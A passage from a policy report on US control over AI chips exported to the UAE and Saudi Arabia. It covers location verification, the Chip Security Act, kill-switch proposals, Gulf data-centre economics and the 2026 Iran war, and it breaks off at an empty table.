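The fullest assessment of the idea is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University published in September 2026. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. GPS, video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. Only pings and in-person inspections met all four criteria.

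The team compared the two methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one assumption about the amount of smuggling, though it still depends on how the team modelled the problem. The team would reserve inspections for following up suspicious results.

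CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study by the Washington think tank IAPS, more optimistically estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Even many times that amount would be small compared with the value of G42's first 35,000 chips, which was roughly $1 billion.

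The more serious doubts are about what the system could achieve. Feldgoise and his colleagues expect it to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but they think its shortcomings "have received insufficient attention". Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. In the system's defense, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an imperfect check would warn export officials at BIS earlier and let them act faster.

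False alarms would be common, because a chip that doesn't respond may have broken. If 10 per cent of the chips on a campus failed each year, a campus with 100,000 of them would have about 27 failures a day. Somebody would have to confirm that those chips were still there. This should be easier in the Gulf than in most places, since the chips are at a few large sites. G42's 35,000 GB300s would fill only about 490 racks, each weighing more than a tonne, and a small team could count those in a few days.

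Pings are much less useful for enforcing the rules inside the UAE. They are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which draws on CSET's work. A delay of a third of a millisecond adds that much to the estimated distance. The whole Abu Dhabi campus covers 26 square kilometres, so a ping could not show that a chip had moved from Microsoft's building to an unapproved company's building next door. The July 2026 rule forbids such a transfer, but only an inspector or an honest operator would notice it.

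CSET recommends that one body keep a record of where each chip is meant to be, even after it changes hands. This could be BIS, the chip designers or an independent organisation. CSET also recommends that an independent operator certified by BIS run the servers, because a company that checked its own customers would have a conflict of interest.

### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

For now, Nvidia has the most location data of any company. Its free Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers monitor their GPUs and prove where the chips are. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds", companies that buy GPUs and rent them out, outside the United States. Core42 and Humain rent out computing, so the requirement probably applies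 to them.

*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that BIS can use the tool's records in its audits. But Nvidia has not given a start date or said what would happen to a company that refused. Voltgrid News adds that the tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Blackwell and newer chips. Any older Hopper chips in the Gulf would therefore need another check.

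Nvidia had been much less willing to discuss tracking in public. In March 2026 its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who trained as a physicist, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's November announcement came three days before a Senate hearing on smuggling, where the witness was its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

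The Chip Security Act would require exporters to have some way of verifying that their chips have not been diverted. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the main options:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- certificates from a company with its headquarters in the United States that it still controls the chips and can account for all of them;
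- pings from a trusted server;
- other mechanisms that the commerce secretary accepts.

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose any one of these. Rehman worries that "periodic" audits might be too predictable and wants some to come at random or at short notice, as in nuclear inspections.

The certificate option would suit the Gulf deals well because Microsoft or Oracle could certify its own chips in Abu Dhabi without pinging them. G42 could do the same only if it moved its headquarters to the United States. That move is one of the ways it might satisfy BIS before its April 2027 deadline.

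The bill's timetable is slow. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. If that version became law in December 2026, the main deadlines would be:

| Deadline | What the Commerce Department would have to do |
|---|---|
| December 2027 | Require a security mechanism for exported chips, and require reports to BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
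| December 2028 | Finish assessing stronger mechanisms |
| Up to two years after the assessment | Decide whether to require the stronger mechanisms, which would be optional |

The original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days for the basic requirement. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened that period. The requirement would apply when a company exported a chip or transferred it to someone else, so it would probably not cover chips that reached the Gulf before December 2027 and stayed with the same owner. The delay gives Gulf buyers another reason to import early.

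Congress seems likely to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, offered a version as an amendment to the House's defence bill in June (Huizenga, 2026). In July *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators would include the measure along with two others on exports to China. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

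*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the three measures, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to them. Congress had not yet published the final text, so the options and deadlines could still change. A year earlier, Nvidia, backed by the White House, had persuaded Congress to drop another chip measure from the defence bill at a late stage.

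### What a chip is used for

If a Chinese company rented computing in Abu Dhabi, a location check would find nothing wrong, because every chip would be where it should be. Someone would have to know who was renting the chips and how much computing they used to catch the company.

The data centre's operator knows most of this from its bills. But it may know little about what customers do with the computing, because customers can encrypt their data and cloud companies promise not to look at it. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft investigated and in September cut the unit off from some storage and AI services. It said it had consulted its own business records but had not read the customer's content, and that it had learned things from the Guardian's reporting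 that it could not have found out itself.

The most ambitious arrangement in the Gulf for monitoring how chips are used is G42's Regulated Technology Environment, under which the company operates its American chips. G42 (2025) describes it as a technology and compliance framework approved under US Commerce Department guidelines, but gives few details of how it works.

Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture", a military term for a single display that several commands can see at once. According to TNW, G42's version is meant to let American officials confirm that nobody is using its UAE clusters in breach of export rules. Helberg called the system "unprecedented" and said it might spread to other members of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains.

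No oil exporter ever got this kind of information from a customer. Saudi Arabia had no system showing which American factories were burning its oil. But the chip-tracking system depends on G42's cooperation, because the company builds it and supplies the data from its own data centres. If relations broke down, G42 could stop sharing the data just when American officials most wanted it. The officials would at least notice that the data had stopped, and could respond by refusing G42 further chips.

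G42's system covers only G42's own clusters. For the rest of the campus, officials rely on American operators' records, which the US government can demand under American law. Microsoft also has the right to audit G42, so it can check some of what G42 tells the government.

*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia now wants neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each needs before it allocates chips to them. Nvidia can also take chips back if the intended data centre runs late. However, the list shows only who the customers are supposed to be on the day of the sale, and an operator can sign up new ones the next week.

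In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested building monitoring into the chip, which could occasionally save a record of the model it was training. Inspectors could later compare these records with the owner's account of the work. This would suit large training runs better than the many small jobs of ordinary cloud customers, and it remains a research proposal. Congress has begun to consider how chips are used as well. Huizenga's amendment would make the Commerce Department study ways to verify whether anyone had illegally "accessed" a chip, as well as whether anyone had diverted it.

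### Stopping a chip from outside

Nvidia maintains that nobody can switch its chips off remotely. In August 2025 it said that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that a secret way in for the US government would also be a way in for hackers. The objection is serious because American hospitals and banks use the same chips, and a flaw in a switch meant for another country's machines could let an attacker stop theirs too.

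The statement was also meant for Chinese customers. China's internet regulator had just summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. According to Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that an American official confirmed the following week that the government was looking at software or physical changes to help track chips. A suspicious buyer could easily take tracking for a step towards an off-switch, though the two are different.

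Researchers have nevertheless worked out how an off-switch could operate. In many of their designs, the chip runs while it holds a valid digital licence and stops or slows down when the licence expires. Only the holder of a secret key, such as the chip's maker or a regulator, can issue a new licence. The owner can load it by hand, so the chip doesn't have to be online.

James Petrie described a simple version of this, called "offline licensing", in a 2024 paper. He estimated that chip makers could add it to some existing chips through a firmware update within about a year, and found that the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. He acknowledged that the scheme would be open to physical attacks without changes to the hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 Center for a New American Security report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, similarly argues that much of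 the technology already exists in commercial chips, but that making it strong enough to resist a determined owner would take more research. No AI chip maker has publicly adopted such a design for export control.

If chips needed a renewable licence to run, Washington would have much more leverage, because it could stop chips already in the UAE. Without an off-switch, a campus that lost 10 per cent of its chips a year would still have about four-fifths of its capacity two years after deliveries stopped. With 90-day licences, all its chips would stop within 90 days of Washington ending renewals, about as long as an oil importer's required reserve would last. The UAE would then need American permission almost as regularly as an oil importer needs tankers, and stockpiling chips would not help.

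Foster plans to propose something similar in 2027. Newsroom America reports that he told MIT Technology Review his bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, which a chip would have to verify before it could connect. The bill would go far beyond the Chip Security Act, which cannot be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the law would explicitly forbid such features, but the clause it quotes only prevents officials from using the act to demand a kill switch. A chip maker could still add one, or Congress could require one in another law.

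### Closing the account

An American company that runs a data centre doesn't need an off-switch in the chip. It can close the customer's account.

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy. The company owns one of India's largest oil refineries, and Russia's state oil company, Rosneft, holds 49 per cent of its shares. A few days later Microsoft suspended its service to Nayara, and staff lost their email and the Teams messaging program. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. It also turned to an Indian email provider, Rediff. Microsoft had restored the service by 30 July.

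The refinery kept running during the suspension because Nayara's business is fuel rather than computing. A company that sold AI services from Microsoft's data centres would have had nothing to sell. The suspension took effect at once, whereas a refused export licence might take years to do the same damage. But it was brief, and Microsoft had acted on European sanctions, without any public order from Washington. An American cloud company can therefore cut off a customer without being asked to by the US government, and may be slow to act when that government does want a customer cut off.

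Closing an account also costs the supplier much less than closing a site. If Microsoft cut off one Emirati customer, it could rent the same chips to somebody else, perhaps within hours while computing power is scarce. A threat to close an account is therefore easier to believe than a threat to shut down a campus full of American equipment. However, the UAE could retaliate against Microsoft's buildings and staff, while India could not easily retaliate against servers outside its territory.

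How much control Washington has in the Gulf therefore depends heavily on who runs the chips:

| Whose chips are they? | Who can check where they are? | Who can see which customers use them? | Who outside the Gulf can stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud companies | The company, from its own records | The company; the US government can demand its records | The company |
| G42 | G42, subject to American audits | G42, and American officials through the shared system | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |
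| Humain | Humain, under reporting terms that the Commerce Department has not published | Humain, under the same terms | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |
| Emirati government agencies | The agency | The agency | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |

Under the 2025 draft deal, American companies would receive four-fifths of the UAE's chips. They could stop most of the computing on the campus, or deny it to chosen customers, without any new technology. Microsoft could cut off ministries that rent from it, but not ministries that bought their own chips. Those ministries may be the largest gap in Washington's control, because they have also not needed an export licence since July 2026, and no public arrangement lets American officials see how they use their chips.

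If G42 sold a majority stake to Americans, its chips would move some way towards the top row. The owners would be subject to American law, but the engineers with access to the machines might still work in Abu Dhabi and answer to Emirati managers. Control over service depends on who holds the passwords and runs the systems day to day, which the sale would not automatically change.

### Would buyers go elsewhere?

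Opponents argue that tracking and off-switches would drive customers away. A buyer that fears an off-switch might pay more for a worse chip without one. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that rushed requirements risk "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies", according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) similarly expected the Chip Security Act to do more harm than good.

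China's behaviour in 2025 gives this some support. After the regulator summoned Nvidia, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, even though Nvidia denied that the chip had a switch. But Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext. If suspicion alone can drive a buyer away, Nvidia gets only limited protection from refusing to build a switch.

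Other buyers have accepted considerable outside control when the product was good enough. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could remotely disable TSMC's if China invaded Taiwan. TSMC has kept buying them because nobody else makes anything comparable. The purpose of the switch probably matters too. TSMC might welcome a switch that stopped an invader from using its factories, and the UAE might accept one that protected its chips from theft more readily than one Washington could use against the UAE.

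The arms trade offers a less clear-cut example. In early 2025 a rumour spread in Europe that the United States could switch off the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to allies. The Pentagon denied it, but the jets do depend on American software and spare parts. Denmark ordered 16 more that October, despite its dispute with the Trump administration over Greenland. Spain chose European aircraft, mainly to spend the money in Europe.

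The objection looks weak for location checks. An honest buyer loses little by showing that its chips are where it said they would be, and may gain faster approval. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that if Fleet Intelligence helped to get GPUs approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". G42 accepted far more intrusive monitoring for the same reason. GeoComply, which supports the Chip Security Act, sells location checks and so would have a commercial interest in it.

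Unlike tracking, an off-switch threatens honest buyers as much as smugglers. An Emirati hospital could follow every rule and still lose its computing power in a dispute over oil prices or Iran. Once Washington used the switch, other buyers would see the risk they were taking, much as oil importers did in 1973, and would start looking for other suppliers. The switch would therefore be most useful as a threat that Washington never carried out, though buyers would not fear it much if they knew Washington had too much to lose by using it.

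Some researchers hope to solve this by sharing control. In the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" that Petrie, Aarne and others have proposed, a secure processor beside the AI chip would enforce rules that several parties had agreed on, and no single party could change them alone. The UAE could reasonably accept such a switch because it could veto changes to the rules, but that veto would also prevent the United States from using the switch to put pressure on the UAE.

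## How far the United States comes to rely on Gulf campuses

Foreign companies found most of the Gulf's oil and paid for the first wells, but within a few decades Gulf governments owned nearly all the wells. AI data centres could give those governments similar power over American companies, which can choose any country before they build but may find it hard to leave afterwards. That depends on who pays for the campuses and how easily American companies could do without them.

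### How the oil companies lost their wells

Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, described the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before an oil company invests, it can choose among several countries and it risks finding nothing, so governments offer it generous terms. Once the oil flows, the risk is gone, the company can't move its wells, and local officials have learned how the business works. The original terms now look too generous, and the government demands better ones.

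Gulf governments made their demands in stages. Saudi Arabia won half of the oil company Aramco's profits in 1950. In 1971 the Gulf producers made the companies accept a minimum tax rate of 55 per cent, and a year later several of them negotiated a 25 per cent ownership stake, due to rise to 51 per cent over about a decade. But Kuwait had taken full ownership by 1975 and Saudi Arabia by 1980. Abu Dhabi stopped at 60 per cent of its main onshore concession, and leaving the rest to foreign companies kept their expertise in the country.

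A company with sunk investments in a country can lose them over a dispute it has no part in. In December 1971, Libya seized BP's share of a large oilfield because Britain had failed to stop Iran from occupying three islands near the Strait of Hormuz. BP threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, but Libya still found buyers.

Vernon's argument works less well for industries whose technology keeps changing. In 1987 the political scientist Stephen Kobrin tested it on manufacturers in developing countries and did not find the steady shift of power towards governments that had occurred in mining and oil. A government that seizes a factory still needs new designs from the company that owned it. An AI campus partly resembles both an oilfield and a factory, since the site cannot be moved but the chips become outdated faster than most factory equipment.

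### Who has paid for the campuses

Most of the money sunk into Stargate UAE seems to be Emirati. State utilities supply the power. G42 is paying for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* adds that G42 probably owns the chips, with OpenAI as the user.

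This could still be consistent with David Sacks's promise that American companies would own most of the computing in the UAE. G42 was due to get a fifth of the chips, and Stargate UAE is a fifth of the 5 GW campus, so G42 could own every chip in Stargate UAE without exceeding its share. The American-owned chips would then go in the other 4 GW, which nobody has built. G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and several chip companies about joining the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

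The chips are by far the most expensive part. Epoch AI estimates that the full gigawatt will cost $37.9 billion, more than the $30 billion usually quoted. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites a Bank of America finding that computing equipment makes up about 80 per cent of a data centre's capital cost. At that share, equipment would cost about $30 billion and everything else less than $8 billion.

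If G42 owns both, it is in the position of Vernon's oil company, with tens of billions of dollars in something it cannot move, and it depends on a tenant that has invested much less. OpenAI has already changed its mind about other sites. It now prefers to lease computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, and has put a British project on hold. It also pulled back from a site in Norway, where Microsoft took over the lease. G42 could probably find another tenant too while computing is scarce, but it would have less choice in a glut.

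Microsoft has more of its own money at stake. It plans to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE, according to DIGITIMES. By Microsoft's breakdown, that total covers 2023 to 2029 and includes about $10 billion for data centres and its $1.5 billion stake in G42. But G42's subsidiary Khazna is supplying the buildings for the 200 MW expansion Microsoft announced in November 2025.

In Saudi Arabia the state is the main investor. In *Why Trump's Gulf Tour Matters for Energy, AI, and Geopolitics*, Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy expected the 2025 deals to create state-owned "national champions of supercomputing", and Humain fits that description. American companies share the cost of some projects. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, counts an "AI zone" planned by Amazon and Humain among the main American initiatives in the Gulf, and the two companies have said they will invest more than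 $5 billion in it.

| | Stargate UAE | Microsoft's 200 MW expansion in the UAE | Humain's own sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the power? | Emirati state utilities | Emirati state utilities | Mainly the state-controlled Saudi utility |
| Who pays for the buildings? | G42 | Khazna, which G42 owns | Humain and its partners |
| Who owns the chips? | Probably G42 | Microsoft | Mostly Humain |
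| Who would lose most if the site closed? | G42 would lose its investment and OpenAI its computing | Microsoft | Humain |

### What a Gulf government could do with a campus

A government that took over an oilfield gained decades of production, which it could sell to almost anyone. If the UAE seized American-owned chips, it would gain a few years' use of ageing machines, and the United States would stop all later deliveries. American customers would leave at once, and other foreign customers might stay away for fear of American sanctions. The AI models stored in the data centre might be the most valuable things there, but their owners could encrypt them, and a stolen model would soon fall behind newer ones.

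Washington could also retaliate against Emirati property in the United States, where Abu Dhabi's funds own stakes in AI companies and data centres. In 1979 it froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The Emirates therefore seem unlikely to seize a campus unless relations between the two countries break down completely.

Milder pressure is more plausible. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a government can make the owners of a data centre take local partners, keep data in the country, pay more tax or share knowledge. They built a financial model of a 100 MW data centre over a twelve-year life, which gives a rough idea of how much some kinds of pressure would hurt. For an American site worth about $10 billion over its life:

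- a one-year delay would cost about $550 million;
- a three-month delay would cost about $178 million;
- a doubling of the electricity price would cost about $441 million.

These figures suggest that Gulf governments would gain little by threatening to raise the price of power. Electricity takes less than 5 per cent of revenue in the model's main case, so a tenant would pay the higher price. Delay gives governments more leverage, because holding up the permit for the next building for a year can do as much damage as twelve years of doubled power prices, and officials can attribute the delay to paperwork. Since the finished campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now, officials could also cite a shortage of electricity on a hot day.

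However, delay hurts a company only if it wants to expand. It also hurts whoever owns the unfinished building, so if G42 is the owner, the UAE would mostly be hurting itself.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have tried to reassure foreign customers about data rules by proposing "digital embassies", which CSIS describes as letting foreign governments and companies keep data in the Gulf under their own national laws. The promise is useful in ordinary times, but the government that made it could change the law in a serious dispute.

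The model also shows that a company's position weakens quickly once it has built. Leaving aside the 2026 war, a data centre in the UAE is worth about 3.5 per cent more than one in the United States, or roughly $350 million per 100 MW. Once the site is running, its chips earn nearly $200 million a month, so a two-month closure would cost more in revenue than the UAE's advantage as a location is worth. At Stargate UAE, though, much of that revenue would be rent that OpenAI pays to G42.

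### How much American computing would be in the Gulf

Running at full power all year, the 5 GW campus would use 43.8 terawatt-hours of electricity. That is 9 per cent of the 485 terawatt-hours that the world's data centres used in 2025, and about 4 per cent of the 1,000 that the International Energy Agency, in November 2026, projected for 2030. An earlier agency projection of about 945 would make it 4.6 per cent. These shares are a little high, because data centres seldom run at full power. Epoch AI finds that large AI sites typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity. At that rate the campus would use 26 to 35 terawatt-hours, or around 3 per cent of the projected 2030 total.

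American reliance depends more on the share of American companies' AI capacity that is in the Gulf, which is tiny at present. Epoch AI still listed Stargate UAE at zero in November 2026, and the first 200 MW has only just entered commissioning. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had licences to bring the equivalent of about 82,000 A100s, or roughly 26,000 H100s, into the UAE. Companies worldwide had by then received about 15 million H100s' worth of chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so the licensed chips equalled about 0.2 per cent of the total.

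The best starting point for a forecast is Epoch AI's count of 99 large AI data centres, which have a combined 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment. The count includes a few foreign sites but leaves out many smaller American ones, so the American total is probably higher. The 5 GW planned for the Gulf campus is about a third of the current 15.7 GW, but the other sites will also have grown by the time the campus is finished.

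The estimates below assume that American companies use the whole Abu Dhabi campus, plus 1 GW in Saudi Arabia by 2030, about half of Humain's target for that year. Both assumptions are on the high side.

| | Gulf capacity | Capacity elsewhere | Gulf share |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the first 200 MW opens | 0.2 GW | 15.7 GW | 1% |
| Early 2028, if Stargate UAE is complete and capacity elsewhere has doubled | 1 GW | 31 GW | 3% |
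| 2030, if all plans succeed and capacity elsewhere has doubled three times | 6 GW | 126 GW | 5% |
| 2030, if all plans succeed and capacity elsewhere has doubled only twice | 6 GW | 63 GW | 9% |

Other forecasts fall in a similar range. Soliman expects the Gulf to take 5 to 10 per cent of new chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11 per cent of the world's computing power by the end of the decade. It lists almost 24 GW of announced gigawatt-scale projects in those countries, including 8.5 GW in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. If the 11 per cent were divided in proportion to announced capacity, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would together have about 4 per cent of the world total.

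A share of that size could still matter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the hosts' potential influence with that of OPEC's members and argue that even a single-digit share of the world's computing would "inflict real costs" if the hosts could credibly take it offline. In 1973, a cut of about 7 per cent in oil output was enough to shake the world economy.

Computing recovers from a loss much faster than oil did, because the supply is growing so quickly. If capacity grows *g*-fold a year, a loss of a share *s* takes this long to make up:

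years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln g

The world's computing power recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that pace new chips would make up for a 5 per cent loss in about three weeks. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, a 9 per cent loss would take a little over three months to replace. World oil output grew by 7 or 8 per cent a year before the embargo, so the 1973 cut removed about a year's growth. Replacing lost computing power would take longer if companies couldn't find powered buildings for the new chips.

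A single company could rely on the Gulf much more than the country does. OpenAI put its capacity at about 1.9 GW in 2025, roughly three times as much as the year before. If capacity kept tripling each year, the company would have about 17 GW by the end of 2027, and Stargate UAE would be 6 per cent of that. If capacity only doubled each year, the share would be 13 per cent. Losing the site would badly hurt the company, so it would have good reason to ask the White House to keep relations with the UAE friendly.

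### Which work could move

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that the policy question is which equipment and kinds of work belong in which countries. It warns that today's investments could become "dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse". Some kinds of AI work are much harder to move than others.

Answering users' questions is the easiest work to move. A company keeps copies of its model in many data centres, and its software can send each question to any of them. If the Abu Dhabi campus closed, a user in Dubai might get an answer from Frankfurt. The round trip would take at least 50 milliseconds, which hardly matters for an answer that takes several seconds to write. It might matter for a spoken conversation or for controlling a machine.

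The other sites need room for the extra work, however. If a company normally uses a share *u* of its total capacity and loses a share *s*, the work still fits as long as

u ≤ 1 − s

A company that lost 5 per cent of its capacity could carry on as before if it had been using less than 95 per cent. If all its sites were full, it would have to raise prices, limit free users or put off research. It could also rent computing from competitors, but in a shortage their sites would be full too.

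A long training run is harder to move because it needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over very fast links. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else they need to resume training, so the work survives if a site closes. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) might take up about 14 terabytes. The company could copy that to another continent in about 20 minutes over a 100-gigabit link. It would then need another large cluster, and would probably have to interrupt a different project to get one.

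Developers can lessen this problem by spreading training across several sites. Google trained the largest model in its first Gemini family across several data centres. In much of the newer training, a model also attempts many separate tasks and learns from the results. These attempts resemble ordinary use of the model, and a developer can run them at distant sites.

Local customers may be the hardest to move, because Emirati banks and ministries may have to keep their data in the country and their systems may depend on equipment nearby. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reported that services from two Amazon data centres in the UAE were still disrupted six months after Iran damaged them in March 2026. But if a campus closed, these customers' losses would fall mainly on the Gulf itself, which gives its governments a reason to keep it open.

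If American companies use computing power in Abu Dhabi mainly to run AI models for users in Asia and Africa, as the UAE hopes, they can leave fairly easily. They would depend on it far more if they trained their best models there.

### Building in the United States

American companies look abroad partly because they struggle to get power at home. Connecting a new power source to the American grid took an average of five years in 2023, compared with less than two between 2000 and 2007, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Large transformers, which utilities need to connect big sites, take on average more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. In the UAE, officials can tell state utilities to put AI projects first.

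Companies can save a year or more by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, instead of waiting for a grid connection. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, got its first 147 MW running in 13 months. But on-site power costs more and becomes difficult at several gigawatts, and GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out until after 2028.

Many Americans also don't want a data centre nearby. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent opposed one in their area. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, local opposition rose from 49 to 61 per cent in four months of 2026, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed. Opponents have persuaded so many local authorities to refuse permits that the refusals have become a bottleneck,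 according to *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

AGSI points out that the US government may be adding to the delays. Imports met 71 per cent of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and the White House has since restricted some foreign grid equipment.

The United States is still a fast place to build AI data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large one takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, and 22 in the UAE. The UAE's lead is small, and the estimate for it doesn't account for the war. The American figure mostly reflects places that welcome data centres, such as Texas, so it could worsen if opposition spread to them. An extra year would drop the United States from second to fifth in their ranking of ten countries.

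### Building in other countries

Finland, Canada and India would then overtake the United States. Finland and Canada have cheap power and cool weather. Most of the ten countries need two to three years to get a data centre running, though Germany needs 42 months. India is cheap but unpredictable. One American company took six years to open a 100 MW site in Mumbai after buying the land.

Some of these countries have plans on the same scale as the Gulf's. Europe 2031 lists announced gigawatt-scale projects totaling 5 GW in India, 4 GW in South Korea, 3.6 GW in Canada and 2.5 GW in Brazil. The combined total of about 15 GW is nearly twice that of the UAE and Saudi Arabia together. Many of these projects may never open, but the same is true of those in the Gulf.

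War makes these alternatives more attractive. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a short conflict that delayed Emirati projects by six months and raised building and insurance costs would leave the UAE slightly behind the United States, and a long one would push it down to sixth. The Emirati plan to split the later phases into smaller, better-protected sites could add to the delay. Stan notes that Reuters could not find out whether officials had approved the plan or how it would affect cost and schedule.

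Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, two of the paper's writers, have changed their minds since 2025, when they called worries about American electricity overblown. A year later they and Teddy Tawil wrote that the United States "cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone", though they still opposed relying only on the Gulf. They want a coalition of democracies that would approve one another's data centres quickly. Speed partly explains how American companies could come to rely on the Gulf even though other countries have energy to spare. If those countries take a year longer to provide it, companies in a hurry may build in Abu Dhabi anyway.

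### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, Trump said at a White House news conference that he would not allow companies to build data centres in other countries. He then corrected himself and said they could, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that Trump also promised to stop a proposed data centre in Finland. Trump gave no tax rate, starting date or list of companies, and admitted that he had not yet told his own officials.

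So far this is only a threat. Congress sets taxes, and Democrats had just won control of it. Trump could act faster through export controls, for instance by ending the July 2026 exemption that lets eight American companies bring chips into the UAE without a licence. That would be a surprising reversal, since he helped to unveil the Abu Dhabi campus. ABC News reports that he also urged Americans to accept data centres in their communities and make developers pay to build there, which suggests that he was thinking mainly about opposition at home.

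Gulf commentators disagreed about what the threat meant for the region. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) described it as a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects there. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggested that uncertainty in Washington could give Gulf technology companies an advantage.

Either could be right, depending on who would pay the tax. If it applied only to American companies that build abroad, they could rent from G42 or Humain instead, much as OpenAI seems to be doing at Stargate UAE. Gulf companies would then own more of the chips, and American companies would have less money invested in the region. But G42 is under pressure to become an American company by April 2027, and if it did, it might have to pay the tax on its campus in Abu Dhabi.

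A tax on every foreign site would also penalise building in Finland and Canada. American companies would lose some of their best alternatives to the Gulf and have to get more of their power from the crowded grid at home.

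## Who protects whom: the security side and the 2026 Iran war

The Gulf monarchies got American protection in return for keeping oil flowing. Washington has made no comparable public promise to protect their AI campuses. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and within a day Iranian drones had hit American-owned data centres in the Gulf. In July Washington eased chip exports to the UAE, partly in return for Emirati help in that war.

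### What Washington has promised

The chip deals and the defence deals are separate. The UAE terms reported by The Straits Times do not require the United States to defend the campus. In its July 2026 Federal Register notice, BIS lists the May 2025 technology deal separately from the UAE's September 2024 designation as a Major Defense Partner. That designation, which only India had held before, brings closer military cooperation and more arms trade but does not oblige the United States to fight for the UAE.

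| Document | Defence | AI |
|---|---|---|
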